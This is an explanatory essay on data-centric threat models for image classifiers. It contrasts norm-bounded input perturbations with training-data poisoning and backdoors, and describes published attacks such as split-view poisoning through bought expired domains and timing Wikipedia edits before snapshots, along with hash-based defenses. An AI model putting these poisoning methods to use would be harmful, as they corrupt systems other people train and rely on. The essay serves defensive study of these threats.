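# Data-centric threat models for vision systems, and why existing defenses fail against them

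## How image classifiers are trained, and the threat model of perturbed inputs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Engineers collect labeled pictures, and a training algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes the decision rules by hand. Classifiers trained this way, nearly all of them neural networks, are now part of systems for face recognition, content filtering and driverless cars, and in each of these uses someone may gain from a wrong answer.

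An attacker can interfere with an image classifier at two points. Input-perturbation threat models describe an attacker who alters the images a finished classifier receives. Data-centric threat models describe an attacker who alters what the classifier learns from, meaning its training images, their labels, or the steps that collect and prepare them. Input perturbation is much better known, and its formal definition shows quite precisely what it leaves out.

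### From labeled pictures to a trained network

A digital picture is a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small color photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A classifier is a function f that maps any such list x to a label. A second list of numbers, the parameters θ (theta), determines which label f assigns to each possible picture. A modern network has millions of parameters.

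Training searches for good parameters using a training set of pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its correct label, and a loss function L(θ, x, y), which measures how bad the network's answer on x is. The loss is usually cross-entropy. The network assigns a probability to every label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct one, so a network that puts 99% on the correct label has a loss of about 0.01, and one that puts 1% on it has a loss of about 4.6. The algorithm starts from random parameters. At each of many thousands of steps, it takes a small batch of training images, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change (the gradient), and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction.

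Engineers would like to minimize the average loss over all the images the system might receive. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as the expected value of L(θ, x, y) over a data distribution D. Nobody has D, so engineers minimize the average loss over the training set instead. Apart from the network's design and some random choices during training, the parameters θ come entirely from the training data.

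Engineers check the trained model on a test set, which the training algorithm never uses. The model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares ordinary classifiers with hardened ones, reports a clean accuracy of 99.5% for the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10.

A network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, split the classifier into two functions, one that extracts features from the image and one that chooses a label from those features. The vector that passes between them, which describes the image just before the final decision, is called the latent representation. Its information seems to lie in the space as a whole, rather than in individual numbers that each detect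 some nameable thing. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit (one number in the vector), then those that most strongly activated a random mixture of units. Both collections shared visible traits, such as a round lower stroke in handwritten digits, to about the same degree. This is why researchers tend to compare entire vectors by the distance between them, as several defenses against poisoned data do. But distance in latent space is a flawed measure of likeness, because two images that no person could tell apart may have representations that belong to completely different classes (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*).

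### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defenses, divides it into goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker's goal may be to cause any error or a specific one. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, wants it to classify a malicious file as harmless, not the reverse. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they know the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where they can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and to keep secret only what they can easily replace, as cryptographers do with keys. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates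 control over training data from control over the data a deployed model receives. It lists control over labels, source code and the model itself as other possible capabilities.

Without a stated threat model, the claim that a classifier is secure cannot be tested. A critic could "break" any classifier by replacing a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog, and a defender could dismiss any successful attack as one the defense was never meant to stop. Carlini and colleagues describe this as a problem of falsifiability, since a defense without a threat model is usually either impossible or trivial to refute. They add that if a defense is claimed to withstand changes up to a stated size, only a successful attack within that size refutes the claim. A successful attack by other means may show that the defense is of little practical use, but it does not refute the claim. By the same rule,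 an attack that alters the training data does not refute a claim that covers only altered inputs.

### The attacker who changes the image

Szegedy and colleagues started the modern work on perturbed inputs. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a different label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return that label while keeping the image valid. For every network and sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of pictures, a well-known network of the time labeled every altered image an ostrich.

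Random noise reduces accuracy far less than deliberate changes do. On handwritten digits, the network still got about half of its answers correct when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digit. Deliberate changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero.

The term "adversarial example" now has more than one meaning. Most of the defense literature uses it in a narrow sense, for an image that the model misclassifies and that is within a stated distance of a normal image to which a person would give the same label. In the broad sense, it is any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake.

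The narrow sense needs a measure of distance. Let δ (delta) be the change, a list with one entry for each number in the image. Two measures, or norms, dominate:

- The L-infinity norm of δ is its largest single entry, ignoring sign. A bound on it limits how far any one number may move and places no limit on how many numbers move.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: square every entry, add the squares, take the root. A bound on it works like a total allowance, which the attacker can spread thinly or spend in one place.

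The most common L-infinity bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Ordinary image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. A common L2 bound on the same images is 0.5, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This allows a change of about 2.3 steps in every value, or about 127 steps in a single value. Changing every value by the full 8 steps would give the perturbation an L2 length of about 1.7, well over the 0.5 limit.

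Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L-infinity norm by noting that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. This argument does not support a bound as large as 8/255, which rests more on convention and on the fact that such changes are usually hard to notice.

With a norm and a bound ε (epsilon) in place, the attacker's task for a given image is:

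max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The worst-case perturbation is the change, no larger than ε, that maximizes the loss of this fixed model. The model's robust risk is the average of this worst-case loss over the data distribution.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so attackers approximate it using gradients, as training does, but with respect to the image instead of the parameters. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, moving each value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, favored by Mądry and colleagues, takes many smaller steps and brings the image back inside the bound after each one. If either method fails to find an image that the model misclassifies, the model may be robust or the search may have been too weak.

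Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why such small changes work. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average absolute value m, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the sum shifts by about 96m, whereas changing one typical input by the same ε shifts it by about 0.03m. The researchers claim that real networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

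Perturbed inputs do reduce classifiers' accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier that scored 99.2% on clean images but 6.4% under the one-step attack with a bound of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255, a network they had hardened against attack scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) notes that researchers report this CIFAR-10 setting most often on RobustBench, the main public ranking of such defenses. The most robust model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack. There may not be much room left for improvement, because *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that people score only about 90% on the attacked images. Roughly a tenth of those images no longer fit their original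 label, so the assumption that a change within the bound preserves the correct label is only approximately right.

### What the formula holds fixed

In the formula, the attacker chooses the perturbation δ, while the parameters θ are fixed because training ended before the attack. The premise is that nobody tampered with the training images or labels.

This restriction was deliberate. Carlini and colleagues list other things an unconstrained attacker might do, such as causing errors in the data pipeline or planting a backdoor (a learned rule that gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever some pattern is present), and they place all of these outside the scope of defenses against adversarial examples. This is reasonable, since no defense survives an attacker who can do anything. But it means that a good score against perturbed inputs assumes that nobody tampered with the model's training.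 Zhao, in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), distinguishes the two threats by what needs protection, which is a finished classifier in the neighborhood of a test image when inputs are perturbed, and the learning algorithm itself when training data is corrupted.

A defense against one threat may not help against the other. If a bright square in the corner of a picture triggers a backdoor, the square changes a few values by far more than 8 steps, so the altered picture lies outside the region that the formula searches. A model could therefore do well on every image inside that region and still have the backdoor. The two best-known defenses against perturbed inputs are adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked copies of its training images, and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input. The standard forms of both rely on a training set that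 nobody has tampered with.

### Whether real attackers work this way

People who had helped build this threat model began to doubt it early. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defenses and found nearly the same rules in all of them: the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it only by a perturbation of small norm. They then looked for a real attacker bound by those rules.

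"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) describes many attackers who can change an image noticeably. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, and a thief can show any image to a stolen phone's face-recognition lock. Gilmer et al. found no compelling example of an attacker whose altered image must be indistinguishable from the original. The standard example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but they pointed out that an attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

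They also tested Mądry and colleagues' defense, the leading one for handwritten digits, against an attacker who scribbles on the background and leaves the digit legible. Its accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled the model, typically within about six attempts, and required no knowledge of how the model works.

Their "test set attack" is even cruder. The attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Defenses that lower clean accuracy make this easier. By Bunzel's figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 model errs on 6.4% of unaltered images and the best ordinary model on 0.5%, so each image is about thirteen times as likely to succeed against the robust model. Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor, disagreed with this part of the argument in the paper itself. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find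 them easily, repeat them, and transfer them between models, and that gradient attacks produce errors with all of those properties.

Evidence from deployed systems supports the critics. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to machine-learning products with millions of users. They concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to a model's pixel inputs but can make larger changes. An attacker who can edit the pixels directly, as with some cloud services, can also replace the whole picture. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models.

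Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, concede that the norm-bounded model is highly limited. They defend it as a minimum test, because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less constrained attacker. This argument is persuasive for altered inputs but doesn't extend to altered training data, since a model may pass the test and still have learned whatever behavior the attacker trained into it. The critics' own categories also leave out altered training data. Even the broadest, which allows an attacker to submit any input, assumes that someone else trained the model on clean data.

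## What a data-centric threat model is

In a data-centric threat model, the attacker influences a model's behavior by changing its training data before training, without having to modify the model directly. The attacker turns the clean dataset D that the victim would have trained on into D′, within a budget that limits how much they can change. The victim then trains on D′ as usual, normally without suspecting anything, and the attack succeeds if the resulting model behaves as the attacker wanted.

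### The two-level formula

Let B(D) be the collection of all training sets that the attacker could make out of D within the budget. Let θ(D′) be the parameters that result from training on D′. Let G be the attacker's score, a number that rises as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then:

max G(θ(D′)), over all D′ in B(D),

where θ(D′) is the θ that minimizes the average of L(θ, x, y) over the pairs (x, y) in D′

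The input-perturbation problem, repeated here for comparison, is shorter:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Both attackers look for the worst case within a limit. But the input-perturbation attacker faces a fixed θ, whereas the data-centric attacker's choice of D′ determines θ through a second optimization, which the victim carries out. A problem with one optimization inside another is called a bilevel problem. Two large surveys of poisoning, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), use this formulation, with small differences in notation.

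The inner optimization means the attacker's search takes much more computation. An attacker can test one δ by running the network once, but testing one D′ exactly requires training a network from start to finish. Training also begins from random parameters, so the same D′ gives a somewhat different model each time, and "the θ that minimizes the average" is an idealization for any large network. In practice, attackers use shortcuts, which Goldblum and colleagues describe as heuristic approaches to the two-level problem. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that B(D) contains no harmful training set.

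Most of the assumptions are in B(D). A budget can limit how many images the attacker changes, how far they change each one, or both. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) describes attacks on language models in the same form, and allows either a limit on the number of poisoned examples or an L-infinity bound on the change to the data. The norms used for perturbed inputs can therefore also be used in a data-centric model, where they apply to training images. For example, one data-centric budget lets the attacker replace any 500 images and their labels, while another lets them shift every image by at most 8/255 without changing the labels. A defense that works under one of these budgets may be useless under the other.

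Researchers disagree about which budgets are realistic. Cinà and colleagues consider it very demanding to assume that an attacker controls a large share of the training set, since victims often collect images from many people. Goldblum and colleagues describe a case where this would be easy because the "attacker" owns the data. A social media company could perturb all its users' photos before uploading them, so that competitors who copy them cannot train good models.

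### Other uses of the label

"Data-centric" is not a standardized term, and much of the work that uses it involves no tampering with training data. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023) reviews 77 papers on how properties of training data, such as the number of samples or the presence of wrong labels, affect robustness to perturbed inputs, and it excludes poisoning. *Exploiting the Potential of Datasets* (2022) uses "data-centric algorithm" for a method that lets a defender rebuild an untampered training set to include perturbed images. *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation* (2022) also uses the term for dataset design. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, uses the term in connection with tampering, applying "data-centric defenses" to measures that prevent poisoning before training begins.

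Similar labels are no more reliable. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) includes run-time adversarial examples in its "data-oriented attacks". *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a self-described data-centric survey, uses "raw data level" for adversarial training on the inputs themselves. Wang and Luan's *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts poisoning in the same "data-to-model" class as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a finished model to ignore its safety rules. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) classifies both poisoning and perturbed inputs as "model-level" attacks. Checking what the attacker can change, and when, is safer than relying on the label.

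The most widely shared vocabulary comes from NIST's current taxonomy, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Its closest term is "data poisoning", which covers an attacker who inserts or modifies training samples. A data-centric threat model is slightly wider because it also covers an attacker who interferes with image collection or preparation.

### How the two attackers differ

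In a data-centric threat model, the attacker commits to D′ before the defender responds. The defender can then filter D′, train on it in an unusual way, or inspect the resulting model. This reverses the order for perturbed inputs, where the attacker studies a model the defender has already trained and then responds. Moving second is an advantage for the defender, and many defenses against poisoning depend on it.

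An attack "before training" can come after a system's release if the system is retrained while in use. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. In all three, the attackers sent bad examples to a system in use, relying on it to keep learning from new data. None of these was a vision system, but attackers have the same opportunity with any image classifier whose operators regularly retrain it on new pictures.

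Poisoning also differs in how many predictions a single change can affect. A perturbation affects only the image it is added to. Even a "universal" perturbation, which fools a model on most images, has to be added to every image the attacker wants misclassified. A poisoned training image affects θ, and every later prediction depends on θ, so one change can alter many predictions long after the attacker has gone. But the rest of the training set dilutes its influence. In a training set of 50,000 images, a single image has a weight of 1/50,000 in the average loss, and the unpoisoned images may pull the parameters the other way. A trigger partly avoids this problem, because if no unpoisoned image contains the trigger, nothing in the unpoisoned data contradicts the rule the attacker wants the model to learn. The number of poisoned images an attack needs has to be determined by experiment.

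A data-centric attacker also doesn't need to know the final model, which doesn't exist yet if the victim trains from scratch. Attackers commonly train a surrogate model on similar data, design the poison to work against it, and hope the poison also works on the victim's model. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Goldblum and colleagues report two attacks that succeeded against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models for its customers. They also report a benchmark in which a different family of attacks proved brittle when the attacker didn't know the victim's network design and training settings. The simplest backdoor attacks, which stamp a patch on some images and change their labels, need no surrogate.

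*A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023) ranks perturbed inputs as a more practical threat than poisoning, because an attacker can produce them without knowing anything about the training data. Poisoners can also manage with little knowledge of that data, but they do need access to it, and how hard that is to get varies greatly between pipelines.

The last difference puts the defender at a disadvantage. Someone defending against perturbed inputs has clean training and test sets, so they can attack their own images and count the errors. A defender against poisoning has only D′ and can't compare it with the clean set D, which may never have existed as a separate file. The test set may come from the same source and have the same faults. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, point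 out that poor labels affect both the trained network and its test results. They were writing about careless labeling in driver-assistance systems, but deliberate mislabeling would distort the test results in the same way.

Some defenders have more to work with. Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may have: the training data (poisoned or not), a separate clean dataset, control of the training procedure, and the model's parameters. Someone who downloads a finished model may have only the parameters. Every defense needs some combination of the four to run at all.

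### What the attacker wants

The score G depends on the attacker's goal. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data poisoning, and each corresponds to a different G:

- Availability attack: the attacker wants low accuracy in general. G is the model's average loss on unaltered images with their correct labels.
- Targeted poisoning: the attacker wants a chosen answer on a few particular images, which they will not alter. G is high when the model gives that answer on those images and correct answers on everything else.
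- Backdoor: the attacker wants a chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. G is high when the model gives that answer on images with the trigger and correct answers on images without it.

Cinà and colleagues write the last two goals as a sum of two losses that the attacker tries to minimize. One is the ordinary loss on clean images, and the other is the loss on attacked images, with the attacker's chosen label in place of the true one. The attacker minimizes the sum on sample images and hopes the result carries over to new images, since attackers usually cannot control exactly what a camera will record.

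The sum includes the ordinary loss because the attacker wants to stay hidden. An availability attack is usually easy to notice because it lowers the model's accuracy. Targeted poisoning and backdoors leave clean accuracy roughly unchanged, so a good test score is no evidence that they are absent. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore argues for reporting the attack success rate as well. Experimenters can measure that rate because they chose the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't.

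These goals partly overlap. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a subset of targeted poisoning because both affect only certain inputs. NIST separates them, which seems more useful for judging defenses, because a backdoor attacker has to get the trigger into a test image, while a targeted poisoner changes nothing at test time. Filtering incoming images for triggers might therefore stop a backdoor attack, but it would not stop targeted poisoning. Other attacks fall in between, with the poisoner targeting a subpopulation of the data, such as all images that share some features.

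An attacker can also poison a model to make it answer more slowly, which makes the service less available without reducing accuracy. In 2022 Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on privacy, but Wang and Luan now cite work in which poisoning made it easier to find out whether a given record was in the training data. Most research on image classifiers, though, concerns attacks that cause wrong answers.

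### What the attacker knows and controls

Vassilev and colleagues also apply the terms white-box and black-box to poisoners, with slightly different meanings. A white-box poisoner knows the training data, network design and training settings for a model the victim has yet to train. The term includes adaptive attacks if the poisoner also knows which defense the victim will use. A black-box poisoner knows little or nothing of this. Most research assumes an attacker between these two, who has, for example, data of the same kind as the victim's.

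Papers often don't say whether the attacker also knows in advance the exact test image that the model should get wrong. Cinà and colleagues found that some attacks depend on this knowledge. Poison designed around one photograph of a stop sign may not work on another photograph of the same sign, which is a serious limitation for an attacker who wants a real car to misread a real sign.

As for capabilities, three of the six in the NIST taxonomy concern data: control of training data, control of test data, and a "label limit", which is really a restriction, since it means that the attacker cannot set the labels of the poisoned images. They combine as follows in the usual form of each attack:

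| Attack | Changes the training data | Sets false labels | Changes test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability attack | yes | often | no |
| Targeted poisoning | yes | rarely | no |
| Dirty-label backdoor | yes | yes | yes |
| Clean-label backdoor | yes | no | yes |
| Input perturbation | no | no | yes |

Research on targeted poisoning has mostly studied clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images are correctly labeled, because false labels would make the attack too easy. An attacker who controls the labels can insert a few copies of the target image with the wrong label, and the model will learn that label. The clean-label setting also fits victims who have their own staff check or assign the labels.

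### Cases at the boundary

By this definition, an attack is not data-centric if it would still have worked had the victim trained on the honest set D instead of D′.

Backdoors pass this test even though, according to Vassilev and colleagues, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The test-time part is much smaller, since the attacker only has to present the trigger, which may not require editing any pixels. Researchers have backdoored face-recognition models using sunglasses and earrings as triggers, which anyone can wear. The sunglasses would not act as a trigger for a model trained on D.

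A sticker designed against a finished model is not a data-centric attack, because the attacker doesn't touch the training data. In one experiment, researchers caused a classifier to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. This is an attack on the model's inputs, limited by the size of the sticker rather than by a norm. Willers and colleagues consider such physical patches especially important for cars, because an attacker can change the road scene without breaking into the vehicle. The same sticker could also be the trigger of a backdoor. A photograph of the misread sign would look identical in both cases, and only the model's training history could show which attack it was. Retraining can also turn the input attack into a backdoor if a fleet of cars records the stickered sign and somebody mislabels the picture, which puts the sticker in the training set.

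Honest labeling errors can produce the same D′ as an attack, but nobody chose them, and Vassilev and colleagues put such flaws outside the scope of their taxonomy. Cinà and colleagues cite work showing that random label flips can be far less harmful than the best-chosen flips, so a model that tolerates 5% random errors may not tolerate 5% malicious ones. However, a defense that works against every D′ within a budget also works against honest mistakes within that budget.

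Direct tampering with a model's weights is not data-centric, although NIST calls it "model poisoning". The attacker skips the inner optimization and picks θ directly. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* gives this attacker a separate budget that limits how many parameters they can change and by how much. Outsourced training is harder to classify. The first widely known backdoor attack, BadNets, assumed a victim who pays someone else to train the model. The malicious trainer planted the backdoor by poisoning images, which fits the formula. But this victim never sees D′, and the trainer could just as well have altered the training code or the weights. The victim therefore can't use a defense that examines training images, though one that examines the finished model might still work. It seems best to count the attack as data-centric only when the victim does the training.

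The most awkward case is an object that misleads a model trained on unpoisoned data. If most of the boats in the training pictures are on blue water, a patch of blue may make the model more likely to predict "boat", and an attacker can exploit that without poisoning anything. By the test above, this is an attack on inputs, since D′ and D are the same. However, the learned rule may look just like a planted one. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data. The definition still separates the two cases because it refers to how the training set came about, but a defender who has only the data and the model may not be able to tell them apart.

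### A white square, measured

Suppose an attacker picks 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, paints a small white square in the corner of each and labels them all "truck". Here D′ differs from D in 1% of its pairs. The attacker hopes the trained model will classify any picture with the square as a truck.

That square covers 3 by 3 pixels, with three color values per pixel, so it changes 27 of the image's 3,072 numbers. Suppose each rises from 0.2 to 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every number then changes by 0.8, so the L-infinity size of the change is 0.8. The L2 size is the square root of 27 × 0.8², or about 4.2.

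The square exceeds the usual L-infinity bound of 8/255 (about 0.03) by a factor of more than 25, and the common L2 bound of 0.5 by a factor of about eight. Within the L-infinity bound, a value of 0.2 can move only to between 0.17 and 0.23, far from white. Robustness within either bound therefore doesn't show whether a model is robust to the square. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) accordingly treats patches separately from "pixel-level attacks", for which it uses the 8/255 bound.

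Raising the bound until it includes the square would not help. With a bound of 0.5, an attacker can already turn any image into the same uniform gray. A classifier gives that gray image only one label, so it cannot be right both when the original showed a cat and when it showed a truck. No classifier could therefore meet a bound of 0.8 for all images.

Very faint triggers are a partial exception. If a model provably gives the right answer for every image within 8/255 of some picture, then adding a trigger of at most that size to the picture cannot change the answer, however the model was trained. Robustness to perturbed inputs therefore rules out some backdoors on the pictures where the proof holds. It doesn't help with targeted poisoning, because the attacker adds nothing at test time. The model is already wrong at δ = 0, on an image that the defender had no particular reason to test.

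## Where an attacker can change a vision system's data

A photograph in a training set often comes from a web server owned by someone the model's developer doesn't know. One program records the photograph's address and another downloads it. A person or a captioning model describes it, and more code resizes it, augments it and batches it with other images. Different people can interfere at each step, and what they can change determines which budgets B(D) are realistic. An attack is strictly an attack on data if it needs no access to the victim's code or to any model's weights.

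| Step | Who can interfere | What they can change | Access to code or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication on the web | The page's owner, or anyone who can post there | The image and its caption | None |
| Download from a list of addresses | Whoever owns the address by then | The image only | None |
| Scheduled snapshot | Anyone who can edit the page | The page, for a few minutes | None |
| Labeling | Annotators, or anyone who can fool a captioning model | The label | None |
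| Resizing | Whoever made the image file | What the network sees after resizing | None |
| Augmentation and batching | Whoever supplies the training code | Images, labels or their order | Code |
| Generating synthetic images | The generator's supplier | The generated images | The generator's weights or training data |
| Starting from a pre-trained model | The model's supplier | The initial parameters | Weights |

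### Buying addresses from a dataset index

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, contains about five billion addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download several hundred terabytes of pictures. Publishers share addresses instead of images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The content at each address can change after publication, even though the list stays the same.

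Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) named this attack split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, because the people who compiled the list and the people who later download from it see different images. The attacker's simplest method is to buy expired domains. Owners rent domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone can take over the name and put new files at the old addresses. The attacker needs the published list and some money, but doesn't have to know when the victim will download.

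To measure how many images an attacker could control by buying expired domains, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centers. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar was offering it for sale. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset's images. (A table in the same paper, dated 2023, gives 0.01% to 0.61% for the same ten datasets.) At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

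Older datasets were easier targets. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010, but only 0.29% of those in the English part of LAION-5B. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because compiling its list of image URLs had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime.

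This attack works only if people still download the images on the lists. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning a "not found" error each time so that nobody received a changed image. They counted an internet address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images under their control and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. Even so, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

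The attacker controls the images but not the captions, which are part of the list. Earlier attacks on models trained on captioned images assumed control of both. Carlini and colleagues instead chose existing captions that suited the attack. To make a model mistake a particular unrelated image for an apple, the attacker buys addresses whose captions mention apples and puts that image at 1,000 of them.

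The researchers simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total for all ten target labels. They then trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. The attack worked for 60% of the targets, using 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) for each. In a second test, they put harmless pictures under captions that LAION had marked as unsafe, and an image filter flagged 90% of those pictures as indecent. Both tests used targeted poisoning on pictures the attacker had picked in advance, so they don't show how well a backdoor would work under the same limit.

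These prices are several years old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count since. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, repeats the $60 and $1,000 figures. The datasets have changed since then. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that LAION-5B's original release is no longer available and that a large portion of its images has disappeared from the web. A missing image doesn't necessarily mean that its domain is for sale, since the site's owner may have deleted the file and kept the domain.

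Buying expired domains has become a large business. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, the security company Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026 and estimated that one group had spent over $7 million on expired names. Those buyers wanted the domains' visitors and reputation, and the report doesn't mention datasets. Still, spending on this scale makes an assumed attacker budget of $60 or $1,000 look very modest.

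### What hashes stop

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. If the dataset's publisher lists the hash of each image as first collected, a downloader can hash each downloaded image and discard any that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning if the publisher computed the hashes before the attack and the downloader checks them.

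After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six of the ten datasets added hashes of their images. The team also added a check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. But hashes help only if the download program checks them. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, yet among the six most popular download scripts for each, the researchers found only one that could verify them.

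Developers have a good reason to leave the hash check off, because websites often recompress, crop or resize their pictures, and any of these edits alters the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a captioned dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, though probably very few are malicious. "Perceptual" hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

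The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference objected that its attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks this protection, including three that came out after they first released the paper. The reviewers have a point, since the weakness is in how people distribute datasets and not in how networks learn. But the fix discards most of the surviving images, so many developers will decline it.

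Hashes also do nothing about an image that was malicious when the publisher indexed it, since the check only confirms that the downloader received the attacker's file intact. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) favors collecting openly licensed images, which a publisher can store and distribute directly. This avoids the problem of changing addresses without losing recompressed pictures, but it also preserves any images that were malicious when collected. The NSA wants publishers to re-download their own images periodically, review any that have changed, and certify to the best of their ability that the dataset was clean at publication. Certification assumes that publishers can recognize poisoned images, which is much harder than noticing a changed file.

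### Editing a page just before a snapshot

An attacker who can't keep control of a page may still be able to change it for a few minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and publishes complete copies instead. Copying of the English edition starts on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but if the copying program reaches the page first, the vandalized version stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues call timing an edit this way "frontrunning."

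The timing is predictable because the program copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. Let t₀ be the time the current copying run starts and tᵢ the time it reaches article i. Then

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where "prev" refers to the previous run. Wikipedia publishes the start times, and an attacker can work out the rest from the public edit history. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the times the researchers later reconstructed. To allow for errors in that reconstruction too, they assumed that an attacker could get within an hour, and about 32% of the reversions they studied took longer than that.

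From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. As the researchers acknowledge, limits on rapid editing and bans on offending accounts would keep a real attacker well below these rates. They made no edits to test the estimates. Some image datasets index many pictures from Wikipedia, but the estimates are based on edits to articles, not replaced pictures. Editors may take more or less time to notice a bad picture than a bad paragraph.

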